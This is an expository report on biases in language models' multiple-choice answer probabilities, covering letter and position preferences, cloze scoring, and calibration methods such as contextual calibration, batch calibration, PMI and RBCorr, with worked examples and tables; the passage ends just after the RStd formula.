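# Priors and calibration in language model answer probabilities

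## How an answer letter gets its probability

Multiple-choice tests are a standard way to measure a large language model's knowledge. The model receives a question with lettered options, and the testing software reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. Researchers take the most probable letter as the model's answer, and often take its probability as the model's confidence. Both uses are complicated by biases in the probabilities that are unrelated to the question, such as a bias toward the letter A or toward whichever option comes first.

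A school-science question about radiators shows the mixture. It asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put it to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, in four different orders. Each order was a *rotation* of the list: every option moves down by the same number of places, and those that fall off the end return to the top, so that over the full set each option appears once at every letter. The model answered A all four times. In the original order A was heat, so the answer was right. In the other three it was wrong, with these probabilities:

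| A | B | C | D | Probability of heat | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | **heat** | light | solar | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| solar | electrical | **heat** | light | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| light | solar | electrical | **heat** | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The last two columns add up to one in every row, so the remaining two letters got practically nothing. "Electrical" drew 0.56 at the top of the list and about zero at B and at C. Heat alone kept a sizeable share away from the top. Averaged over the three rows, heat has 0.40, light 0.23, and solar and electrical 0.19 each, which puts the right answer first even though the model never chose it in these orders. Some of the probability evidently follows the *option content*, meaning the text of an option wherever it appears, and some of it stays with the *option letter*, the symbol in front. (The letter A also always marks the first line here,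 so the table cannot separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the place.)

### From logits to letter probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, often with the preceding space attached. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and a model might give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write a sentence, the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution.

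The network's direct output is a list of raw scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and they can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ after the text $x$, and $V$ is the whole vocabulary, then

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_u)}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the denominator makes the results sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. The split of 0.56 to 0.44 on the radiator question therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.24, and the split of 0.68 to 0.32 to a difference of about 0.75. An extra 0.3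 on the logit of heat's letter would have corrected two of the three wrong answers.

A multiple-choice prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and the next token ought to be one of the letters. Other tokens still receive some probability. Researchers commonly discard it and rescale what the letters hold. With $L$ for the set of letters offered, the *letter probability* is

$$q(\ell \mid x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x)}{\sum_{m \in L} p(m \mid x)} = \frac{\exp(z_\ell)}{\sum_{m \in L} \exp(z_m)}.$$

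The sum over the vocabulary cancels, so a softmax over the letters' logits alone gives the same probabilities. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, and commercial interfaces that expose either usually return log-probabilities, though they may do so only for the most probable tokens. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which read ratings from 0 to 5 in this way, had only the twenty most probable tokens from OpenAI's models. It gave any missing digit the smallest value among those twenty, which slightly overstates the model's uncertainty.

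Rescaling hides how much probability the model gave the four letters in total. Suppose it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 as the next token. Rescaling turns these into 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the same as if the model had put all its probability on the four letters in those proportions. The letter probability is therefore the probability that the model writes a given letter next, given that it writes one of the four. In an invented example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the most probable next token is the word "Zygote", yet the model gets the point because the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

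The choice between raw and rescaled probabilities has large effects on measured confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) used both to compute the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for five small models on five benchmarks with five prompts each. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference came from Mistral-7B-Instruct judging the sentiment of film reviews under one of the prompts, where the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after rescaling. A paper that reports only one version needs to state which probability it used.

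The *first-token readout* takes the letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. Rescaling doesn't change the result, because it divides all the letters' probabilities by the same sum. The readout became a default largely through MMLU, a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The MMLU prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved questions, adds the new question and ends with "Answer:". The evaluation software then compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% by this method in 2020, while its smaller versions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the readout as the protocol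 of the mainstream evaluation frameworks. It is still in use. For example, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) extracts the logits of the four letters at the last position of the prompt and applies softmax to them.

An answer letter can correspond to more than one token. Llama 3.1, for example, has one token for a bare "D" (number 35) and another for "D" with a space before it (number 423). The token with the space naturally follows a prompt that ends right after the colon, while the bare letter follows a prompt that already includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open models and found higher accuracy with the space inside the answer token. The gain was usually a point or two (Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9% on MMLU), but one large model gained over 11% on another benchmark. The switch also changed which model ranked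 first on MMLU.

### Scoring the text of the options instead

*Cloze* scoring is an older method that uses no answer letters. The prompt contains only the question, and the software tries each option's text as the continuation. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the main material of the Earth's core. The software puts "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" after "Answer:" one at a time, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, and picks the option with the highest total. Because the competing options are never in the prompt, their order cannot affect the result, and neither can a bias toward particular letters.

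Cloze scoring also has problems. Each additional token lowers an option's score, so long options start at a disadvantage. Some evaluators compensate by dividing the score by the number of characters. Others divide the option's probability by the probability of the same text after a bare "Answer:", which helps options with unusual wording ("Whirlpool bath" is a less likely phrase than "Bathtub" whatever the question). An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense because the prompt leaves out the other options. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) raised a more basic objection, that the method does not separate how likely a text is as an answer from how likely it is as a piece of English. Cloze scoring also needs a separate pass through the network for each option, while the lettered format needs only one for the whole question.

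The best method for measuring what a model knows depends on the model. Gu and colleagues scored 15 models with both methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school-science questions, the eight weakest models were close to chance with letters but above it with cloze scoring. Llama3-70B, the strongest, got 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with cloze scoring. They also tracked one model through training. Its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was informative before then. Models evidently have to learn to answer with a letter separately from learning the facts.

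Those models are now old, but the pattern has held up. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, judged scoring methods by whether results improve steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Cloze scoring did better for models of 2 billion parameters, and letters became increasingly competitive in models of 7 billion or more. They also tested a hybrid that lists the options without letters and then scores their text, which lets the model compare the options without having to choose a letter. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, the tendency to over-choose certain options shrank in most cases, but accuracy usually fell too.

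Scores from different methods are not interchangeable. Hugging Face ran llama-65b through three implementations of MMLU. It scored 0.636 when the software compared the probabilities of the four letters, 0.637 when the model had to generate the letter, and 0.488 when the software compared the probabilities of each letter together with its full option text.

### Base and post-trained models

A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Phi-3-mini was first trained this way, on 3.3 trillion tokens according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). Given a question and the word "Answer:", a base model predicts how such a document would continue, and the probability of each answer letter is part of that prediction.

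A *post-trained model* is a base model after further training to follow instructions. The developer trains it on examples of good responses or on human or automated preferences between responses, or uses reinforcement learning to reward correct results. The version of Phi-3-mini that answered the radiator question was post-trained. For Phi-4, a later model in the same family, the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes one round of training on examples, with about 8 billion tokens, and then two rounds of preference training. Post-training changes the logits that the first-token readout uses, so a base model and its post-trained version can give different letter probabilities for an identical prompt, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

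Evaluators often test base and post-trained models differently, too. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, scores base models by the probability of each option's text and has post-trained models write out an answer. For many commercial models, evaluators can use only written answers. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that its evaluators switched from token probabilities to generated letters because many interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not provide the probabilities. Research on letter probabilities therefore relies heavily on models with publicly downloadable weights, which are seldom the strongest available.

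### What it would mean for a probability to reflect knowledge

In one sense, a letter probability reflects what the model knows if it depends at all on the content of the options. Reordering the options tests this, since a probability that depends on content will move with that content to its new letter. A model that always gave 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to A, B, C and D would fail the test completely. Phi-3-mini partly passes on the radiator question. The heat option got a probability of at least 0.32 in every position, but A got more than half of the probability whichever option it contained.

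A model can choose the same option whichever letter labels it and still be wrong, so checking accuracy requires an answer key. For example, a model that had learned that radiators give off light would always choose "light", wherever it appeared among the options.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. Checking this takes many questions with known answers. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the probabilities can change while the answers stay the same. Doubling every logit on the radiator question would raise the 0.56 for A to 0.62 and the 0.68 to 0.82 without changing any answer. A model that gave 0.25 to every letter of every question would be almost perfectly calibrated if the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters, even though its probabilities would not help identify the right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues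 found that GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24%.

The literature blurs these questions partly because it uses "calibration" in two senses. The first comes from instruments. A kitchen scale that shows 20 grams when empty gives usable readings once it is zeroed. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in this sense. It estimates how far a prompt tilts GPT-3 towards certain answers and removes the tilt. The second sense comes from statistics and means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on seven in ten of the days a forecaster gives a "70% chance of rain". The paper separates the two senses in a footnote, which compares its procedure to zeroing a voltage meter and calls statistical calibration a distinct goal. Later work has not always been as careful with the name. "Batch calibration", for instance,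 divides out an average preference for each label without measuring how often the answers are right.

From here on, this report uses *calibration* only in the statistical sense and calls the instrument sense *prior correction*. The *prior* is the part of an answer's probability that does not depend on what the question and the options say. It includes *letter bias*, a preference for a letter as a token wherever it appears in the list, and *position bias*, a preference for a place in the list whatever letter marks it. *Selection bias* is the visible result, a tendency to choose certain letters too often, whatever the cause.

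The radiator question shows the difference between prior correction and calibration. Suppose the prior favoured A over each of the other letters by two to one. Dividing out that prior would change 0.56 against 0.44 to 0.39 against 0.61, making heat the more probable answer in the first two rows of the table. In the third row, A would still be narrowly ahead, at 0.52 to 0.48. Whether 0.61 accurately reflects the model's chance of being right is a question of calibration, which dividing by the prior does not guarantee.

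## Preferences for common and recent words, and their correction with an empty input

Dividing out a prior requires an estimate of it. The answer to a single real question can't supply one, because it combines the prior with the model's knowledge about the question. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues replaced the question with an empty one and recorded which answer GPT-3 still gave the highest probability. The answers in their tasks were words, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews, but the problem is the same as with letters. Most later correction methods started from theirs.

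### Three biases in GPT-3

The film-review prompt contained a few example reviews labelled with their sentiment, followed by a new review without a label. The software compared the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. Reordering the same four examples could raise the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when a complaint about Disney sequels came before praise for an independent film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

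Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. *Majority label bias* is a preference for the most frequent answer among the examples. When most of the example reviews were positive, GPT-3 answered "Positive" too often on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The bias also appeared when the model completed facts such as "Obama was born in". After four solved examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the example answers, while only 24.7% of the correct answers did. On DBPedia, a dataset of texts on 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating that example's topic.

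*Recency bias* is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the preference for the most frequent answer. After three positive examples and a final negative one, nearly 90% of the predictions were "Negative". In the fact-completion task, GPT-3 repeated each of the first two example answers about 8 percentage points more often than was correct, the third 14 points more often and the fourth 16.

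*Common token bias* is a preference for words that are frequent in the training data. DBPedia has the same number of texts on each topic, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topic names, the correlation between a name's frequency and the rate at which GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67. This is moderate evidence at best, because there are only 14 names and a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation.

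Later tests support the general idea better than these particular explanations. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, varied the balance of eight examples on 197 two-answer tasks with Llama 2 and Mistral models. The balance hardly mattered until one of the two answers had a single example or none. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on five models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two of these, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, write from left to right, and the other three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. Some effects of example order were the opposite of what both recency and majority bias would predict. In the 14 cases where one word of a pair was clearly more common, the model over-used that word in only 7, no better than chance.

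The models still preferred certain words. Guo and Yuan gave them only a bare "Answer:", without examples or input, and in 28 of 37 cases the word that scored higher was the one the model later over-used. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. Many of the label pairs were unrelated to the task (the labels for film reviews included "wet" and "dry"), which makes such failures more likely. But even with "positive" and "negative", Qwen3.5 called 88% of a balanced set of reviews positive.

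### Dividing out the answer to an empty input

All three biases shift the probabilities toward one answer, and a shift is easy to undo once its size is known. With one of the prompts, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews more than 50% for "Positive", but it gave the positive reviews even more. A cut-off of 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly. Finding that cut-off requires labelled reviews, which someone prompting a model with four examples usually doesn't have.

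Zhao and colleagues' method, *contextual calibration*, estimates the shift without labels. It keeps the prompt and its examples, puts "N/A" in place of the new review and records the probability of each class. It then divides the probabilities for every real review by the recorded ones. If $C$ is the prompt with its examples, $x$ the real input and $x_0$ the empty one, the corrected answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{p(y \mid x_0, C)}.$$

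For the empty input itself, this ratio is one for every class, so the correction leaves no preference where there is no evidence.

With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave the empty input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive and 38.2% of being Negative. Suppose a real review gets 60% Positive and 40% Negative. Dividing each probability by the one for "N/A" gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the corrected answer is Negative. Rescaled to sum to one, the ratios become 48% and 52%. The same correction can be made by subtracting logits. Positive leads by 0.41 for the review and by 0.48 for the empty input, so after subtraction Negative leads by about 0.08. In effect, the correction raises the cut-off for answering Positive from 50% to 61.8%.

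The original paper gives a more general form of the method, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wp + b)$, where $p$ is the list of class probabilities, $W$ is a diagonal matrix with the inverse of each recorded probability, and $b$ is zero. The added softmax never changes which class comes first, but it does change the probabilities, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to read them as confidence. For example, a review at 95% Positive ends up at 92% with plain rescaling and at 80% with the softmax.

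The correction greatly improved accuracy where GPT-3 had been doing badly. On news stories with four possible topics, the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% without any examples, and from 61.0% to 85.9% with four. In the four-example case, the standard deviation between different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, the 2.7-billion-parameter model rose from 59.1% to 79.9%. The correction made little difference where the model was already accurate. With eight example reviews, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 95.6% before the correction and 95.3% after it.

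The choice of empty input also affected accuracy. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random keystrokes. "abc" did better than "N/A" on the reviews and worse on the news stories. Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, and concluded that there are many good choices. Every string they tried improved accuracy on these two tasks, but the results should not have differed by ten points if every string measured the same prior.

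### Common wording and length in option texts

Cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the option texts, avoids letter preferences, but the texts have priors of their own. When the question is which nation in North America is the most populous, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the first option reads "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) attributes such errors to the many ways of writing the same answer. "USA", "United States" and "U.S. of A." split the probability of one answer, and only one of them is on the list. This *surface form competition* does no harm when the model writes freely, because any of the wordings will do, but in a multiple-choice test it penalises an option for having common synonyms.

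In one of their examples the text is "The bar closed because", and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3am". GPT-3 gives the first option the higher probability. Their correction compares this with the option's probability after a short generic phrase, here the word "because" alone, and scores the option by

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})},$$

where $y$ is the option, $x$ the full text and $x_{\text{domain}}$ the generic phrase. This quantity is a version of *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another. It puts "it was 3am" first. By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x)/p(y) = p(x \mid y)/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ is the same for all options. The winning option is therefore the one that would make the question most probable.

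Holtzman and colleagues used this symmetry to test their explanation. They reversed the items, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after "it was 3AM so" and after "it was crowded so". The scored text was then the same for both options, so different wordings could not compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" had lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction, but in the reversed direction the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12.

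The accuracies in the same experiment support the explanation less clearly. On the original items, the largest GPT-3 scored 85.2% with plain probabilities and 89.2% with PMI. On the reversed items, it scored 83.6% with every method. If competition between wordings were the only problem, removing it should have raised the accuracy of plain probabilities, but their accuracy fell slightly. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original items have more natural phrasing. This may explain the drop, but it would also mean that the two versions differ in more than the competition between wordings.

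PMI still did well as a scoring rule. With the largest GPT-3 model, it was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets, and it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of the ARC science questions, apparently because many of the right answers there are stock phrases. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, wrong endings often sound odd even without the passage, and dividing by the probability of the text removes that clue. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, likewise found that popular datasets may favour models that rely on cues in the options alone. A correction that lowers the score on such a dataset may still better measure how the model uses the question.

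A second prior is the penalty on long options, which is usually corrected by averaging the log-probability over the tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes a version that divides by bytes instead, so that the score does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the words. Averaging over tokens can favor long options too much, because the later tokens of a familiar phrase are nearly certain once the first has appeared. Suppose a one-token label has probability 0.10, and the tokens of a three-token label have probabilities 0.02, 0.90 and 0.99. The products are 0.10 and 0.018, so the short label scores higher. The geometric means are 0.10 and 0.26, so the long label scores higher after averaging, even though its first token is improbable.

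Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, observed both errors when Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions by topic. It chose "Health" and "Sports" too often with plain probabilities, and "Business & Finance" too often with averaged ones. They got the best results by averaging first and then dividing by the averaged probability after an empty input. Over eight datasets with multi-token labels, this method reached a macro-F1 of 63.5, against 54.2 for plain probabilities. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that gives every class equal weight. Contextual calibration applied to the unaveraged products scored only 15.4. They explain that short labels have a high probability after an empty input, so the division lowers their scores too much and the model chooses long labels almost regardless of the question. The division can't be the only cause, since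 PMI also divides unaveraged probabilities and usually helped GPT-3.

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that averaging often over-corrects, leaving a bias toward long answers. He proposed the newest length correction, *Bayesian accuracy*, which sets an explicit prior over answer lengths and computes each option's posterior probability under it. This removes linear length effects, in which each additional token changes the score by the same amount. The rule needs no extra passes through the network, and its length bias was consistently lower than that of either older rule across the benchmarks he tested. It corrects only for length, not for common wording. Cho et al. (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, found that plain and length-normalised scores are both affected by superficial features of the options. Their score measures only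 how far the question shifts the probabilities, and it stayed stable when they modified the options.

### Where the empty input misleads

Contextual calibration works only if the model's answer to "N/A" shows the same preference that distorts its answers to real inputs. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is that "N/A" has associations of its own. On three sets of reviews, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, favored "positive" slightly more after the correction than before, and a longer string of "N/A" strengthened this preference. Random English words did not have this effect.

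The second reason is that part of the prior comes from the vocabulary of the task. Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J random words and asked whether the text was hateful or neutral. The model favored neither label when the words were random English words, but when they were drawn at random from a collection of tweets about hate speech, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. "N/A" contains none of these words, so it cannot be used to measure the preference they cause.

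Their remedy, *domain-context calibration*, builds the empty input from random words in the unlabelled test texts, matching the average text length. It records the class probabilities for this input, repeats the process 20 times, and uses the average in place of $p(y \mid x_0, C)$ in the division. On three tweet datasets, including the one on hate speech, GPT-3 with eight examples had an average macro-F1 of 47.4. Contextual calibration raised it to 49.8 and domain-context calibration to 61.8. Without examples, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9.

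Fei and colleagues also tried to remove the prior by renaming the classes from "neutral" and "hate" to "X" and "Y". The tweets' vocabulary then no longer favoured either label, but the original names with domain-context calibration still gave the best result. A meaningful label's associations apparently help the model with the task as well as biasing it, so a meaningless label removes the help along with the bias.

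Random words also fail when a task depends on the relation between two texts. In QNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, an empty input puts "N/A" in both places. The two texts then match exactly, which looks like a "yes". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested both corrections on a small version of PaLM 2, a Google model from that year. Its accuracy on QNLI was 81.2% without correction, 56.9% with contextual calibration and 65.6% with domain-context calibration. Averaged over 13 tasks, both corrections slightly lowered this model's accuracy, though both improved the accuracy of a larger version of PaLM 2.

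The broadest test, in which Reif and Schwartz applied the corrections to ten models and 279 tasks, was also unfavourable. They measured bias separately from accuracy. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made the bias substantially worse in post-trained models. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed on post-trained models when the prompt had eight or more. They suspect that placeholders and jumbled words are unlike anything in the curated post-training data, and that a model's response to them therefore has little to do with its response to ordinary inputs.

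An empty input is harder to construct for a multiple-choice question than for a film review, because the question still needs something after each letter. Keeping the answer options means the input isn't empty, but without them the model has no list of answers, and any preference for the first or last answer on a list may not show.

### Estimating the prior from real inputs

The alternative is to average over real inputs, on the theory that the differences between them cancel and the shared preference remains. *Batch calibration*, the method of Zhou and colleagues, takes a batch of $M$ unlabelled inputs, averages each class's log-probability over the batch, and subtracts the average:

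$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[ \log p(y \mid x, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(y \mid x_i, C) \right].$$

About ten inputs were enough for a usable estimate. The small PaLM 2 scored 82.5% on QNLI, slightly above its uncorrected result, and its average score over the 13 tasks rose from 66.2% to 74.4%. With labelled examples, one can also choose a strength by which to multiply the average before subtracting it, where zero means no correction and one means full correction. This raised the average score by another percentage point, mostly from gains on a few tasks, so full correction was usually close to the best choice.

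Reif and Schwartz estimated the prior from the examples in the prompt. Their *leave-one-out calibration* removes one example, so that the model cannot copy its label, then asks the model to classify it using the remaining ones and records the probabilities. After doing this for every example, they average the probabilities within each group of examples that share a correct label, then average across the groups so that an unbalanced set of examples does not distort the estimate. With 8 or 16 examples, this gave clearly higher accuracy and lower bias than contextual and domain-context calibration, including on the post-trained models, but accuracy still differed considerably between classes.

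*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, February 2026) makes a similar correction using a separate labelled sample. It averages the log-probability of each answer over about 100 questions, with equally many correct answers of each kind, and subtracts these averages from the answers' log-probabilities on all other questions. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured bias as the share of answers that would have to change for the model to give each answer as often as it is correct. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 59.0% and a bias of 41% before correction. RBCorr raised accuracy by 28.9 percentage points and cut bias to about 1%.

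On the lettered questions of MMLU the picture was different. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the same base model under three corrections:

| MMLU subjects | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 52.5% | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Social sciences | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| STEM | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
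| Other | 68.3% | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The empty input gave a badly wrong estimate of the letter prior. The estimates from real questions did not lower accuracy, but they barely raised it, even in the STEM subjects, where RBCorr cut the bias from 15% to 4%. A moderate preference for some letters changes the answer only when two options are nearly tied, and correcting such cases will turn some right answers wrong. Correction helped older models more. On Llama 2, RBCorr raised MMLU scores about as much as PriDe, which estimates the prior by reordering the options.

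Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether an estimate from one setting works in another. They changed the dataset, the model or the prompt, one at a time, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. This happened in 22% of the cases with a new dataset, and in 10% with a new model or a new prompt. The criterion is strict, but the averages over all cases are hardly better. An estimate borrowed from another model in the same family did not improve accuracy on average and slightly increased the bias. Llama 3.1 evidently has no single prior for the answer "yes", so the prior has to be measured separately for each combination of model, dataset and prompt.

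Guo and Yuan made the most recent comparison, in October 2026, on 45 cases in which a model gave nearly the same label to every input. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them and a PMI correction repaired 4. Batch calibration restored an even split between the labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. The even split is weak evidence, since subtracting the average usually puts about half of the inputs on either side. The accuracy in the 36 cases is better evidence, because it means the model's probabilities still distinguished the inputs even though its answers did not. In the other nine, the corrected probabilities held no useful information.

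### How often each class is correct

Every one of these methods also needs an assumption about how often each class is correct, and in most of them it stays in the background. Contextual calibration makes an empty review come out at 50% Positive. That is the right answer if half of all reviews are positive. If 80% are, the sensible answer to an empty review is 80%. The general correction multiplies by the true frequency $\pi_y$ of each class after dividing out the estimated prior $\hat{p}_y$:

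$$q(y \mid x) \propto \pi_y \, \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{\hat{p}_y}.$$

The review that the model gave a 60% probability of Positive had a corrected probability of 48% when both classes were equally frequent. If 80% of reviews are positive, the corrected probability is 79%, so the answer is Positive again.

The methods differ in where the assumption enters:

| Correction | Source of the estimate | Assumption about the classes |
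|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | "N/A" and similar strings | Equally likely when there is no input |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | Equally likely given only the task's vocabulary |
| PMI | Option text after a generic phrase | Each option equally likely to be right before the question, however common its wording |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled inputs | Equally frequent in the batch |
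| Leave-one-out calibration | Examples in the prompt, averaged by label | Equally frequent in the test; the examples may be unbalanced |
| RBCorr | Labelled sample with balanced classes | Equally frequent in the test |

Batch calibration is the most vulnerable to a wrong assumption, because an uneven batch distorts the estimate itself. If an unbiased model always gives the correct class 90%, and nine of ten reviews in a batch are positive, the average favours Positive only because most of the reviews are positive. Subtracting that average moves the cut-off to about 85%, so a new review at 80% Positive would become Negative. On a balanced labelled sample, the model's averages would be equal, so RBCorr would change nothing.

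Whether the preference counts as a bias or as knowledge about the world depends on which texts the model will classify. A prior of 0.95 for "hate" is a large error on the hate-speech tweets, where the two classes are nearly balanced, but it may not be far off for all the texts on the internet that use the same vocabulary.

Assuming equal frequencies is much safer for answer letters, because test designers can shuffle the options so that each letter is correct equally often. Yes-or-no answers and sentiment labels may not be equally common, so correcting toward equal frequencies for them requires some evidence that they are.

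## Preference for a letter and preference for a position

When the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a model that answers D far more often than A has a preference that its knowledge can't explain. The answer counts don't show whether that preference is for the letter D or for the last position, because D is always the last option in a normal four-option prompt.

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that, on 50 test questions about research papers, chose A and B 8 times each, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its developers then asked each question with the answer options in three different orders and took a majority vote. This corrected two answers on a separate set of questions, but it could not show whether the system preferred the letter D or the last position, because D stayed at the bottom of the list in all three orders. Separating the two preferences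 requires listing the letters in another order or removing them.

### Moving every correct answer to one letter

Most later work on the problem starts from experiments that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2023. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge. The main tests left out solved examples, which could have introduced other preferences.

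Their *answer-moving test* places every correct answer at the same letter, first A for the whole benchmark, then B, and so on. A model without a preference would get the same score each time. These are the accuracies on MMLU for four of the models:

| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B, post-trained | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
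| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B gained 15 points when all the correct answers were at A and lost 12 when they were all at D. The post-trained Falcon model lost points at A and gained them at D. GPT-3.5-turbo led Llama 30B by 14 points on the original test but trailed it by 3 when every correct answer was at A, so moving the answers can change which model scores higher.

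### Measuring the preference with RStd

The simplest measure of selection bias is a count of how often the model chooses each letter. This count is misleading when the correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 questions from Ukrainian examinations for judges, in which the correct answer is A 28.9% of the time and D 21.5% of the time. A model that answered every question correctly would choose A more often than D without having any preference for the letter A.

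Zheng and colleagues therefore used *recall*. The recall of a letter is the model's accuracy on the questions where that letter is correct. If $R_\ell$ is the recall of letter $\ell$, $\bar{R}$ the average recall and $K$ the number of letters, their measure is the standard deviation of recalls, or *RStd*:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell}\left(R_\ell - \bar{R}\right)^2}.$$

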